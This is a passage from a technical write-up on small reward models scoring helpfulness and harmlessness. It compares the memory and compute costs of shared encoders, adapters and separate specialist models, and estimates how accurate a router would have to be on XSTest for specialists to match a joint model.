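| One 135M encoder, *k* heads | *P* + *kd* | 0.27 GB | 1 | 1 |
| One 360M encoder, *k* heads | *P* + *kd* | 0.72 GB | 1 | 2.7 |
| One 135M encoder, *k* adapters and heads | *P* + *k*(*a* + *d*) | 0.28 GB | *k* | 5 |
| *k* separate 135M models | *k*(*P* + *d*) | 1.35 GB | *k* | 5 |
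| One 1.7B encoder, *k* heads | *P* + *kd* | 3.4 GB | 1 | 12.6 |

Separate adapters save memory but not compute. A rank-16 adapter on two square matrices in each layer of SmolLM2-135M has about 1.1 million parameters, less than 1% of the encoder. But each adapter changes the encoder's vectors, so scoring a response on all five dimensions takes five passes. If only one dimension matters for a given prompt, one pass is enough.

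Separate adapters and separate models both prevent gradient conflict, because the objectives share no trained weights. A developer can also choose a learning rate for each dimension, or add a dimension later without retraining the rest. The drawback is that a dimension with little data can't benefit from the others, whereas the single score in SMORM benefited from the ratings. Separate adapters for helpfulness and harmlessness seem untested in small reward models.

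In Tanwar and Atanasova's results, two small specialist models can outperform a larger shared one. Two SmolLM2-135M specialists, with 270 million parameters between them, score 70.3% and 70.6% on their own objectives, while the joint SmolLM2-360M model scores 68.5%. GPT-2 shows the same pattern, with 69.2% and 70.3% for the two small specialists and 68.2% for the joint medium-sized model. The joint SmolLM2-1.7B model does better than the small specialists, at 73.2%, but has more than six times as many parameters as the two SmolLM2 specialists combined.

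The specialists have an advantage in this comparison because the test pairs are already sorted by objective. In use, a system would need a router, a component that selects which specialist scores the response based on the prompt. On XSTest, a perfect router would send prompts that deserve a refusal to the harmlessness specialist and the rest to the helpfulness specialist. Averaged over the six encoders, accuracy would be 95% with a perfect router and 52% with a random one, compared with 75% for the joint model.

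If the router is equally accurate on both kinds of prompt, it has to route about 77% of them correctly to match the joint model. That may be hard for a small model, because XSTest's harmless prompts are written to sound dangerous. Using separate models removes the interference between the objectives, but the router still has to recognise when a request is actually dangerous, which was difficult for the joint encoder.
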